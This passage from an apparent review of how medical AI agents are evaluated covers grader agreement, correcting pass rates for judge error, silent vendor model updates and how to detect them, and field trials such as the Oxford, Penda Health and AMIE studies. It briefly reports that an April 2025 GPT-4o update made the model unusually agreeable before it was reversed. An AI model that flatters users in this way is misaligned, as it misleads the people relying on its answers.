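Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The HealthBench figures give a kappa of roughly 0.36.

Graders tend to agree more when the question is more specific. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians judged whether short answers were correct, with an average kappa of 0.61. The average was 0.81 in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which used detailed rubrics but compared each physician with a consensus of colleagues, which tends to raise the figure. Agreement in that study fell to between 0.48 and 0.69 on whether a model had applied the evidence properly to the patient. In *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface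 for Wearable Health Data* (2026), four physicians rated health summaries and agreed moderately on relevance, less on harm, and not at all on whether the reasoning was "justifiable".

Replacing a few unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement, because differences between individual physicians explained only 2.4% of the variation in their HealthBench verdicts. Missing information mattered more. Physicians split on 28% of cases in which the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13% both where nothing was uncertain and where the medicine itself was uncertain. A hospital should therefore give its graders the whole record, although this will resolve only a small part of the disagreement.

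Developers often defend a language-model judge by showing that it agrees with physicians as much as physicians agree with each other, which can be a low standard. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), the best judge agreed with physicians 68% of the time on one set of cases, and the physicians agreed with each other 67% of the time. Three leading models also gave different grades to the same answers when using the same rubric.

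### Correcting for grader error

If testers know how often a grader errs, they can correct the pass rate. Let $p$ be the true share of successful runs. The grader passes a share $Se$ of the true successes (its sensitivity) and fails a share $Sp$ of the true failures (its specificity). The observed pass rate $q$ combines successes that the grader passes with failures that it lets through:

$$q = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

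Solving for the true success rate gives

$$p = \frac{q+Sp-1}{Se+Sp-1}$$

Epidemiologists have used this formula since 1978 to correct for imperfect diagnostic tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to language-model judges. Suppose a judge passes 80% of the ward agent's runs and, measured against physicians' labels, has an $Se$ of 0.95 and an $Sp$ of 0.70. The formula then gives a true success rate of $0.50/0.65$, or about 77%.

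The correction adds uncertainty because the hospital has to estimate $Se$ and $Sp$ from a limited number of labels. If the judge grades 300 runs and is checked on a separate 100 true successes and 100 true failures, the 95% interval around the 77% is about 9 points either way. If the hospital treated the judge as perfect, it would report 80%, plus or minus 4.5 points.

METR's division by 0.68 is a special case of this formula, with $Se$ at 0.68 and $Sp$ at 1, so it assumes that maintainers never accept a bad change. If they accepted 10% of bad changes, an acceptance rate of 34% would mean a true rate of 41%, not 50%.

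Correction cannot produce a reliable pass rate if the judge hardly distinguishes success from failure. The weighted labels in the τ²-bench study imply that GPT-4.1 mini, as a judge, passed about 97% of successful runs and 92% of failed ones. The correction divides by the difference between these rates, about 0.045, so a change of one point in the observed pass rate would move the corrected rate by more than 20 points. Grader errors also distort measures of consistency such as pass^k. If a judge wrongly failed 5% of successful runs at random, an agent that never failed would appear to have a pass^8 of only 66%.

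### Why each site has to check its grader

Suppose a second hospital also observes a pass rate of 80%, but the judge catches only half of the failures there, so $Sp$ is 0.50. The true success rate is $0.30/0.45$, or about 67%. If the second hospital used the first one's correction, it would report 77%, which is ten points too high.

Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the agent's success rate differs at the new site, as long as $Se$ and $Sp$ stay the same. There is good evidence that they often change. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured $Se+Sp-1$, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one. When Mistral Large graded biology answers, the figure was 0.38 for one model's answers and 0.09 for another's. In one comparison, a shared correction for two models made the better one look worse, with apparent statistical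 confidence.

Judges may also miss more successes when runs are long. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three judges on web-browsing runs. The judges passed 84% to 88% of the successful runs among the shortest third, but only 18% to 48% among the longest third. Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and they caution that length alone may not explain the drop. Still, if an agent needs more steps to search one hospital's records, that hospital would be unwise to assume that the judge works as well there as it did elsewhere.

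The judge's error rates can also change when the tasks stay the same. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) points out that a system may start answering the same prompts in a different style, and that the judge may react to the style. A hospital that switches to a new model should therefore recheck the judge as well as the agent.

Physicians can do this by regrading a random sample of the hospital's own runs. Suppose the judge passes 80% of 2,000 runs, and physicians regrade 200 of them. If the judge passed 81% of those 200 and the physicians pass only 70%, the judge's pass rate in the sample is 11 points too high. Subtracting 11 points from 80% gives the hospital's best estimate for all 2,000 runs, 69%. This method doesn't need $Se$ or $Sp$ from elsewhere. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, Ameur and colleagues found that a borrowed correction was wrong by up to 25 points, while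 a more refined version of random regrading was wrong by less than 0.3 points on average.

### When the experts disagree

All these corrections treat the physicians' verdict as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that human graders don't disagree, or have already settled any disagreements by an agreed procedure. When physicians remain split, the judge's error rates depend on which physician the hospital asks, and may even depend on the day it asks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reread borderline breast biopsies repeated their own earlier reading only 53% of the time.

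A hospital can at least report the split. Suppose three physicians grade 200 runs. All three accept 140, all three reject 20, and they disagree about the other 40. The success rate is 70% if a run needs everyone's approval and 90% if it needs only one physician's. More runs would make both figures more precise but wouldn't bring them closer together. The graders may resolve some of the 40 disagreements by seeing more of the record. Others may reflect differences in how much risk each physician is willing to accept, and for those the hospital has to choose a policy. The 20 runs that everyone rejected need attention under any policy.

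### Comparison with ordinary professional work

One reply is that hospitals don't require physicians to give answers that every colleague would accept, so they shouldn't require this of agents. On this view, an agent's work is good enough if graders who don't know who wrote each answer rate it as highly as a typical professional's. The US Food and Drug Administration has suggested a comparison with a panel of clinicians.

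METR's study shows why such a baseline helps. Without the human-written changes, readers would have blamed the AI agents for every rejection. A baseline can also show how imperfect ordinary work is. In *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, physicians rated written answers to cases from Kenyan primary care. A clinician's answer had an estimated 11% chance of getting a high rating for not omitting critical information, compared with more than 90% for each of five language models.

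The format may explain part of that gap. A clinician who writes two correct lines may know much more than the answer contains, while language models tend to write at length. A grader's leniency cancels out of a comparison only if it affects both sides equally, and Fiedler's results show that it may not, even when both sides are language models.

Equal average ratings can also hide different kinds of error. Suppose an agent and a group of nurses both give good advice 90% of the time. The nurses' bad answers might mostly be incomplete, while a few of the agent's contain a tenfold overdose. The hospital needs to count such errors separately and, because a rubric score may miss them, use a method that can detect them.

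The baseline also depends on the hospital. Typical work at a university hospital may differ from typical work at a small rural one, so an agent could give the same answers at both and outperform the staff at only one. A fair comparison also has to include the physician's review of the agent's work. Comparing the ward agent's unsigned drafts with the orders staff place today would leave that review out, so the hospital has to let physicians use the agent.

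## Monitoring studies: models that vendors change

Giving physicians access to the agent takes months, and the vendor may change the underlying language model during that time. The hospital's earlier test results would then apply to a previous version of the agent.

Statisticians mostly worry about the reverse problem, in which the data change but the model stays fixed. EuroSCORE increasingly overestimated the risk of heart surgery because the model stayed the same while the death rate fell. In the notation for $R$, the distribution $P_{\text{new}}$ changed while the model $f$ stayed fixed. With a hosted language model, $m$ can change even if the tasks stay the same.

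The two problems need different checks. A frozen predictive model gives the same output for the same inputs, so the hospital has to check it on new patients with known outcomes rather than rerun it on old cases. The hospital can detect a changed language model by resending old questions and comparing the replies, even without knowing the right answers. The ward agent can have both problems at once. If its success rate drops in March, the vendor may have changed the model, or nurses may have started asking harder questions. Rerunning February's questions on frozen copies of the records would help to distinguish these causes.

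### How a hosted model changes

Software reaches a hosted model through an endpoint, an address that accepts requests for a model by name. The vendor can replace the model's weights without changing the name. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reports that DeepSeek did this with "deepseek-chat", which went through ten documented releases in nineteen months. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users noticed that it had become unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed the update within four days, but the name did not change, so researchers who had tested the model days earlier could not know whether their findings still applied.

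A vendor can also keep the weights fixed and change other parts of the system, such as the hidden instructions, safety filters, numerical precision, serving software or hardware. Some of these changes are accidental. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) describes three bugs at Anthropic in 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests.

The same model can behave differently at different hosts. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, repeatedly sampled replies from the open model Kimi-K2 as hosted by several companies. In November 2025 the model was completely stable at Moonshot, its developer, while at DeepInfra nearly every check detected a change.

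Finally, the vendor can retire a model, as happened to one of the 12 models in AIPatient Arena. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of language models in biomedical papers. In 41.6% of them, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the 15 models it named were no longer available by mid-August, about two months after the measurements.

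Requests to a retired model fail, but the failure is not always obvious to users. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined open-source applications and found that some programs caught the error and displayed it as if the model had written it. A nurse using an agent built this way might mistake an error notice for an answer.

### What a pinned version guarantees

A pinned version is a model name, often containing a date, that the vendor promises to keep pointing to the same weights. An alias, such as a name ending in "latest", moves to newer versions. Pinning prevents the largest changes until the vendor retires the version, but parts of the system around the weights can still change.

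Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, tried to measure how much still changes behind a fixed model name. Replies from one of OpenAI's older interfaces include a code that identifies the configuration of the servers that produced them. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt, with the same settings, 11,600 times to each of six model names. The four dated versions returned 37, 77, 129 and 163 different codes. Even for the most stable of these four, the most common code appeared in only 18.8% of replies.

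Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that an auditor can't tell from a pinned name which system they reached. That seems right, but the answers may be the same even when the codes differ. OpenAI doesn't publish exactly what the codes stand for, and many of them may belong to servers that behave almost identically.

### What vendors disclose

Abraham and Bucknall examined whether outsiders could tell from public information when a model had changed. They scored nine vendors on 29 questions, using documentation, terms of service and ordinary access to the models.

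| What the vendor provides | Vendors |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| A documented version that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the versions that aliases currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| Changelog entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A safety report that names the exact version tested | 1 of 9 |
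| A way to verify that the model in service is the one tested | 0 of 9 |

Outsiders usually learn when a vendor launches a model, but much less often when an existing one starts to behave differently. Only three or four of the nine documented such changes (the paper gives both figures). OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for instance, doesn't specify which dated version produced its results. It calls the tested systems "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while customers request versions with names like "gpt-5-2025-08-07".

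The zero in the last row reflects a demanding standard. Abraham and Bucknall measured only what an outsider can check, so every vendor may still be serving exactly the model it tested. One of them did all the scoring, although the other audited the evidence. Other rows matter more to a hospital that tests its own agent, because it needs pinned versions and notice of changes to know whether today's model is the one *it* tested last month.

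Better identification of model versions is technically possible. Replicate, a company that hosts other developers' models, labels each deployment with a code computed from its contents and keeps old deployments available.

### Log-probability tracking

A hospital that isn't told when a vendor changes a model can watch for changes itself. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a very cheap way to do this. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and then picks one. Some endpoints return the logarithms of the highest of these probabilities. Fine-tuning typically alters all of a model's weights, so it tends to shift these logarithms even for a prompt unrelated to the new training.

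The method works as follows:

1. Every hour, send the single letter "x" and request one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
2. Compare 24 consecutive samples with the next 24. The numbers vary a little even when nobody has changed anything, because servers process requests in batches and may send successive requests to different hardware.
3. Average each token's log probability within each group of 24. If a token is missing from a reply, use the lowest value in that reply.
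4. Average the absolute differences between the two groups over all $n$ tokens:

$$S=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

5. Flag a change if $S$ exceeds 1 and is also at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average for that endpoint.

An $S$ of 1 means that a typical token has become about 2.7 times more or less likely. The second condition prevents repeated alarms at endpoints that are always noisy.

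A version of the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning (training on one extra example) in laboratory tests on five small open models. The team then tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. An endpoint-year in the table is one endpoint tracked for a year.

| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
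| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

At GPT-4.1's prices, tracking one endpoint hourly costs $0.14 a year. Asking the model 100 multiple-choice algebra questions every hour would cost $332 a year and be worse at detecting small changes.

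Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. Nobody has confirmed any of the suspected changes, so the number of false alarms is unknown. When the team asked about some of the earlier ones, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly.

Ristea and Mavroudis counted dozens of server codes, while the other study saw no changes at OpenAI's endpoints. The two studies cover different months, but together they suggest that servers with different codes can give nearly the same output. OpenAI's models may still change sometimes. If each endpoint changed 0.43 times a year on average, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years, and a higher chance if one vendor's endpoints tend to change together.

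In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect model changes without log probabilities, because only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned them. They find prompts for which two tokens are almost tied as the first token of the reply. A tiny change in the model breaks the tie, so one of the two tokens stops appearing. They tracked 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched a public changelog entry about Together AI redirecting a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a different one with 14 billion. Hourly tracking would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year.

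### Detected changes and harmful ones

A method that can detect one step of fine-tuning will also flag changes that no nurse would notice. When Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at the hosting company Parasail, the company confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. The switch may not have affected the quality of the answers.

Harmful changes can also go undetected. If a vendor added a filter that blocked questions about opioid doses, the model's reply to "x" would probably stay the same. An alarm is a good reason for the hospital to rerun its own cases, but they are still worth rerunning when there is no alarm.

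The best-known claim that updates made a model worse comes from *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. But the June version had begun to put formatting marks around its code. Once the researchers removed this extra text, 70% of its programs passed, so the correctness of its code had improved.

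*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a critical reply to the first version of the paper, made a similar objection to a test of identifying prime numbers, in which all 500 numbers were prime. The March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite", so a change in the model's usual guess looked like a loss of ability. Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers and found that accuracy still fell, from 84% to 51%. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because they drew the composites at random and most such numbers have an easy factor like 2 or 3. The critics had ruled out such shortcuts by using composites with no factor below 30, and they concluded that every version was guessing.

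The critics also pointed out that a change in format can break a product. If the ward software accepts draft orders in only one layout, an agent that adds formatting marks will fail no matter how good its orders are. But the study is weak evidence of silent updates, because it compared two dated versions that customers could tell apart.

### The change rate between versions

An average score can hide most of what an update does. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose measuring the share of cases whose result differs between two versions. If $v(t)$ is the result on task $t$, such as pass or fail, the change rate is

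$$D=P_{t\sim T}\big[v_{\text{old}}(t)\neq v_{\text{new}}(t)\big]$$

Suppose the hospital runs 1,000 cases before and after an update:

| Cases | Pass after | Fail after | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 840 | 60 | 900 |
| Failed before | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| All | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is 90% both times, but 120 results changed, so $D$ is 12%. Abbas and colleagues note that a change rate above zero isn't a failure in itself, since some results change for the better. Whether the update is acceptable depends on which cases changed. If the 60 gains are in letters to families and the 60 losses are missed orders for blood cultures, the hospital should reject the update.

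Real updates show the same pattern. GPT-4's accuracy on US medical licensing questions fell by about four percentage points between March and June 2023, while 12.2% of its answers changed.

Some of any measured change is due to chance. If an agent had a 90% chance of passing each case, two runs of the *same* version would give different results on $2\times0.9\times0.1=18\%$ of cases, which is more than the 12% in the example. The hospital should therefore run the old version twice and compare the results. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5 on an opinion survey. Two runs of the March version gave different answers on 2.8% of questions, and two runs of the June version on 7.0%. The March and June versions gave different answers on 27%, so most of that difference must have come from the update.

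### Testing an update before adopting it

Chishti and colleagues propose that organisations that use a model should run their own tests to decide whether to accept an update. The organisation writes down its requirements and sets a threshold for each. It groups its test cases by the kind of harm a failure could do and scores each group separately, so that an improvement in writing letters can't offset missed infections. It holds back the update if any group scores below its threshold.

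In a small trial, they ran 25 coding prompts three to five times on each of seven Claude models through the chat website. Login and database code stayed fairly stable from model to model, but tasks that required a strict data format often broke. One model's database code passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suggest an unannounced change to the infrastructure, but ordinary variation between runs would explain the result just as well.

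Chishti and colleagues also acknowledge that they set their thresholds by intuition. Thresholds are hard to choose because a strict one will reject some good updates. If the hospital requires a perfect score on 50 cases, an agent that succeeds on 99% of cases will fail the gate about 39% of the time, since $1-0.99^{50}\approx0.39$.

A gate also works only if the old version remains available. If the hospital has pinned the version, it can test the new model while nurses keep using the old one. Nurses may already be using the new model when the tests start if the agent relies on an alias, and the hospital can then only switch the agent off or move to a backup.

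Refusing updates also has a downside, because many of them are improvements. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether documents are relevant to a search. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgments, but moving back lost 21.8% of the newer one's, which implies that the newer model made about 19% more correct judgments. A hospital that refused the update to avoid the 6.7% loss would have missed a much larger number of new correct judgments.

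In principle, a hospital could keep both versions and send each question to the one more likely to answer it correctly. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for signals that predict which cases a model will start getting wrong after an update. The best signal depended on the task and the pair of versions, and many signals require access to the model's internals, which vendors of closed models don't provide.

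Developers retrain or replace predictive models too, as Epic did with its sepsis model. The idea of counting the cases that an update breaks came from research on image classifiers. Before language models were common, researchers found significant shifts in a third of the hosted prediction services they tested.

### How long a validation result stays informative

The answer depends mostly on who controls the model.

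| Arrangement | What is likely to change first | Rough time until then |
|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights on the hospital's own servers | Patients, staff or questions | Depends on the ward |
| Pinned version from the vendor | The vendor retires it | About 16 months after release |
| Open model at an outside host | The host changes something | About eight months |
| Alias | The vendor redirects it | About two months for "deepseek-chat" |

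If the hospital runs the agent on its own servers, it can freeze the serving software too. It then has the old problem of a fixed model in a changing world, so it still has to test the agent on new cases.

The 16-month figure for a pinned version comes from two examples. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2024 and retired it in October 2025, and OpenAI released the first GPT-5 in August 2025 and scheduled its retirement for December 2026. A hospital that adopts a model four months after release and spends another four months testing it would have about eight months of use left.

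The figure for outside hosts comes from the log-probability study. Providers other than OpenAI, Azure and xAI had 34 suspected changes in 31.5 endpoint-years, or about 1.1 per endpoint per year. If changes occur at random at that rate, half of all endpoints will have changed after about eight months. At Fireworks' rate, it would take about four months.

An old validation result is still somewhat useful after a vendor changes its model. If the hospital reruns its old cases and 3% of the verdicts differ, the pass rate on those cases can't have moved by more than three percentage points. If a program can compare the outputs, as it can with draft orders, physicians need to regrade only the cases whose order changed. This saves little work on written advice, because a new model will word almost every answer differently, so someone has to read them all again.

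## Field studies: whether test results predict results in use

Rerunning old cases after an update tests the agent by itself. On the ward, a nurse decides what to tell the agent and a physician decides what to do with its drafts, so an agent that does well in tests can still fail to help patients. Field studies measure what people achieve with a system, but they show whether earlier tests were informative only if someone compares the two sets of results. Few studies do this as directly as a University of Oxford trial.

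### The Oxford trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied whether language models help people decide what to do about symptoms. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best action for each, choosing from a five-point scale that ran from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

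Between August and October 2024, 1,298 UK adults acted as patients in medical scenarios. Three groups each consulted one model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and questioned it directly.

| Who answered | Named at least one relevant condition |
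|---|---|
| Model, given the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, at some point in a conversation with a participant | About 69% |
| Participant, after the conversation | Less than 34.5% |

The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, but participants who used them did so less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose correctly about as often as those participants, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

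The models performed about 26 percentage points worse in conversations with participants than when given the full scenario, largely because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of the necessary information. Sometimes the model was at fault. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, but one was advised to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

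The score fell by at least another 34 points between a model mentioning a relevant condition and participants listing their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of these were correct. About 39% of the conditions participants then listed were correct, so participants were hardly better than the models at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

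The participants were paid £2.25 to act from a script. People with a real headache know more about it than a script contains and have more reason to read the answer carefully. Participants also listed only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that gave a longer list when asked directly had more chances to be right. But these objections don't explain why the control group did better, since it had the same scripts and scoring.

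Standard tests would not have predicted how well participants did when using the models. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the models mostly scored above the 60% pass mark. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario, while fewer than 20% of the participants using it got that scenario right.

Language models acting as patients did not predict the human participants' results much better. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios from the ones people did well on. With only ten scenarios per model, the trial can't rule out a modest relationship between simulated and real results. A hospital would still be unwise to rely on the simulation, because the trial didn't detect such a relationship.

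### Who supplies the input

A sepsis model takes its inputs from the patient's record, both in a test and in use. In the Oxford trial, doctors wrote the input for the test, but members of the public wrote it in use. The testers created this distribution shift by giving the models better information than users do. So open-ended input is a problem partly because users can ask anything and partly because they choose what to leave out.

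The ward agent is less exposed to this, since it can look up vital signs and lab orders that the nurse doesn't mention. But if the nurse notices that the patient's wound looks infected and neither types nor records it, no tool can retrieve that observation.

An agent can also ask users questions. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, randomised 13,917 Fitbit app users to five versions of an agent built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Participants described their own symptoms between June 2025 and April 2026. One version let the user guide the conversation, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. An answer counted as correct if one of the first five suggestions matched the diagnosis that the participant later reported getting from a clinician. The versions that interviewed users were correct in 72% to 78% of cases and were on average 28%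 more accurate than the user-guided version. All five versions used the same model, so the difference in accuracy came from the prompt.

This evidence is newer and more realistic than the Oxford trial's, but Breda and colleagues scored only the agent's list, not what the participants concluded from it. In the Oxford trial, accuracy fell more at that later stage. Only 1,228 of the participants in the newer study, about 9%, reported a clinician's diagnosis.

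The study also included something close to a classical external validation. Breda and colleagues collected 1,509 conversations from a panel of the general US population, whose illnesses differed considerably from those of the Fitbit users. Accuracy was 72.6% in the panel and 77.7% among the Fitbit users, a small drop for such a different mix of illnesses, although an automated grader produced both figures.

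Real users also differ from the simulated ones used in many agent benchmarks. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role, keeping the agent and the scoring unchanged. The language models were more cooperative, gave their details earlier and rarely pushed back when the agent made a mistake. As a result, the agent tended to succeed more often with simulated customers than with people.

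The size of the error depends on the simulator. Zhou and colleagues grouped tasks by difficulty and compared the agent's success rate with simulated customers to its rate with real ones. With GPT-4o as the customer, the rates differed by 9.6 percentage points on average, not much more than the 8.1-point difference between separate groups of people. With GPT-5.1, a newer and more capable model, the difference was 17.2 points.

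A simulator that works well at one site may also work badly at another. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, and found that simulated users were the worst substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. If two hospitals tested an agent with the same simulated nurses, the results might predict its performance well at only one of them.

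### Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Kenya, staffed mainly by clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, sends a clinician's notes to a language model, which returns green for no concern, yellow for optional advice or red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge. AI Consult is simpler than the ward agent because it takes no actions, but it too can help patients only through the staff who read its output.

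Penda's quality team audited 100 responses from the tool's first version in 2024. The team scored 85 of them 4 or 5 out of 5 and judged none harmful. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits and often ignored correct advice. The audit of the advice's quality could not show whether clinicians would follow it.

Penda then rebuilt the tool to run automatically in the background. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied this version, which used GPT-4o, in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Half of the clinicians in each clinic had the tool. Physicians graded the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved the tool. The table shows, as a percentage, how many fewer errors clinicians with the tool made than those without it.

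| Type of error | First month | Next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Ordering tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, the reductions in diagnostic and treatment errors were small and could have been due to chance. The clinics used GPT-4o throughout, but Penda changed much else. During that month, Penda adjusted the prompt so that the tool stopped asking for tests the clinics didn't offer. Replies had slowed when many clinicians used the tool at once, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds. From March, colleagues coached each other, and managers showed clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers.

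At the start, 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red warning. That share fell to 20% among clinicians who had the tool and stayed at about 40% in the other group, for whom the tool ran without displaying anything. Penda made several changes within a few weeks, so the study can't establish which ones mattered. The two periods' confidence intervals for treatment errors also overlap. Still, someone who had tested only the first month's configuration would have concluded that the tool did little for diagnosis or treatment.

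A more serious limitation is that the error rates come from written notes. A tool that reminds clinicians to write things down will improve their notes even if they treat patients exactly as before. The physicians who graded the notes also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance, with kappas between 0.22 and 0.29. When GPT-4.1 graded the notes instead, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 21.5%. Either GPT-4.1's grading overstated the effect or the physicians' inconsistent grading diluted it. OpenAI funded the study, and several OpenAI employees co-wrote it.

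Patients reported no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) then examined patient outcomes in a randomised trial. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025 and randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which now used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care and suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

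Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the tool group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The difference probably changed direction because the two groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the tool group and 9% of those in the control group.

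Clinicians with the tool had about 1.7 times the odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. This repeated the earlier finding that the tool improved notes, but patients' health did not detectably improve. The University of Birmingham's announcement, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, described the trial more favourably, though those decisions were also graded from notes.

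The trial may have missed a benefit from the tool. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, and their estimate is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The control group may also have benefited from the tool indirectly. Korom's study ended four days before the trial began, so some control clinicians had probably just spent weeks learning from the tool's warnings.

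Uptake was again weak. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 92% of them wholly or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in 57.3%. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow it was justified in 28.4%. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, unlike the campaign that accompanied the better results in March.

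### Patients at a Boston clinic

AMIE is a Google system that interviews patients by text and suggests diagnoses. In earlier tests with trained actors as patients, it had matched or outperformed primary care physicians. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 real patients between April and November 2025. Each patient talked to AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment in Boston, while a physician watched and could stop the conversation. The clinician who saw the patient received the transcript.

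None of the 100 conversations had to be stopped, which gives 95% confidence that the true rate of such stops is below about 3%. Eight weeks later, physicians established the final diagnosis for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments. AMIE had listed that diagnosis for 90% of them and ranked it first for 56%. Graders who didn't know the source rated the diagnoses and the safety of the treatment plans about equally for AMIE and the clinicians, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money.

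The tests with actors therefore predicted the quality of AMIE's diagnoses fairly well, but did not show that its plans would be less practical, probably because actors don't have to get to a pharmacy or pay for a scan.

The 90% is probably somewhat too high. For 52 of the 98 patients, a clinician made the final diagnosis without a confirming test, and may have read AMIE's suggestions first. Patients also had to speak English, use a computer and have a single complaint that didn't concern mental health or pregnancy. After 50 conversations, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the results average over two agents.

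The study had no control group, so it can't show whether AMIE improved anyone's care. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Barr, 2026) did have one, and included 802 people in the US. Clinicians judged that 67.2% of those who used an agent to prepare for an appointment had prepared comprehensively, against 50.6% of the control group. Later studies will need to test whether the appointments themselves go better.

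### Customer service at Alibaba

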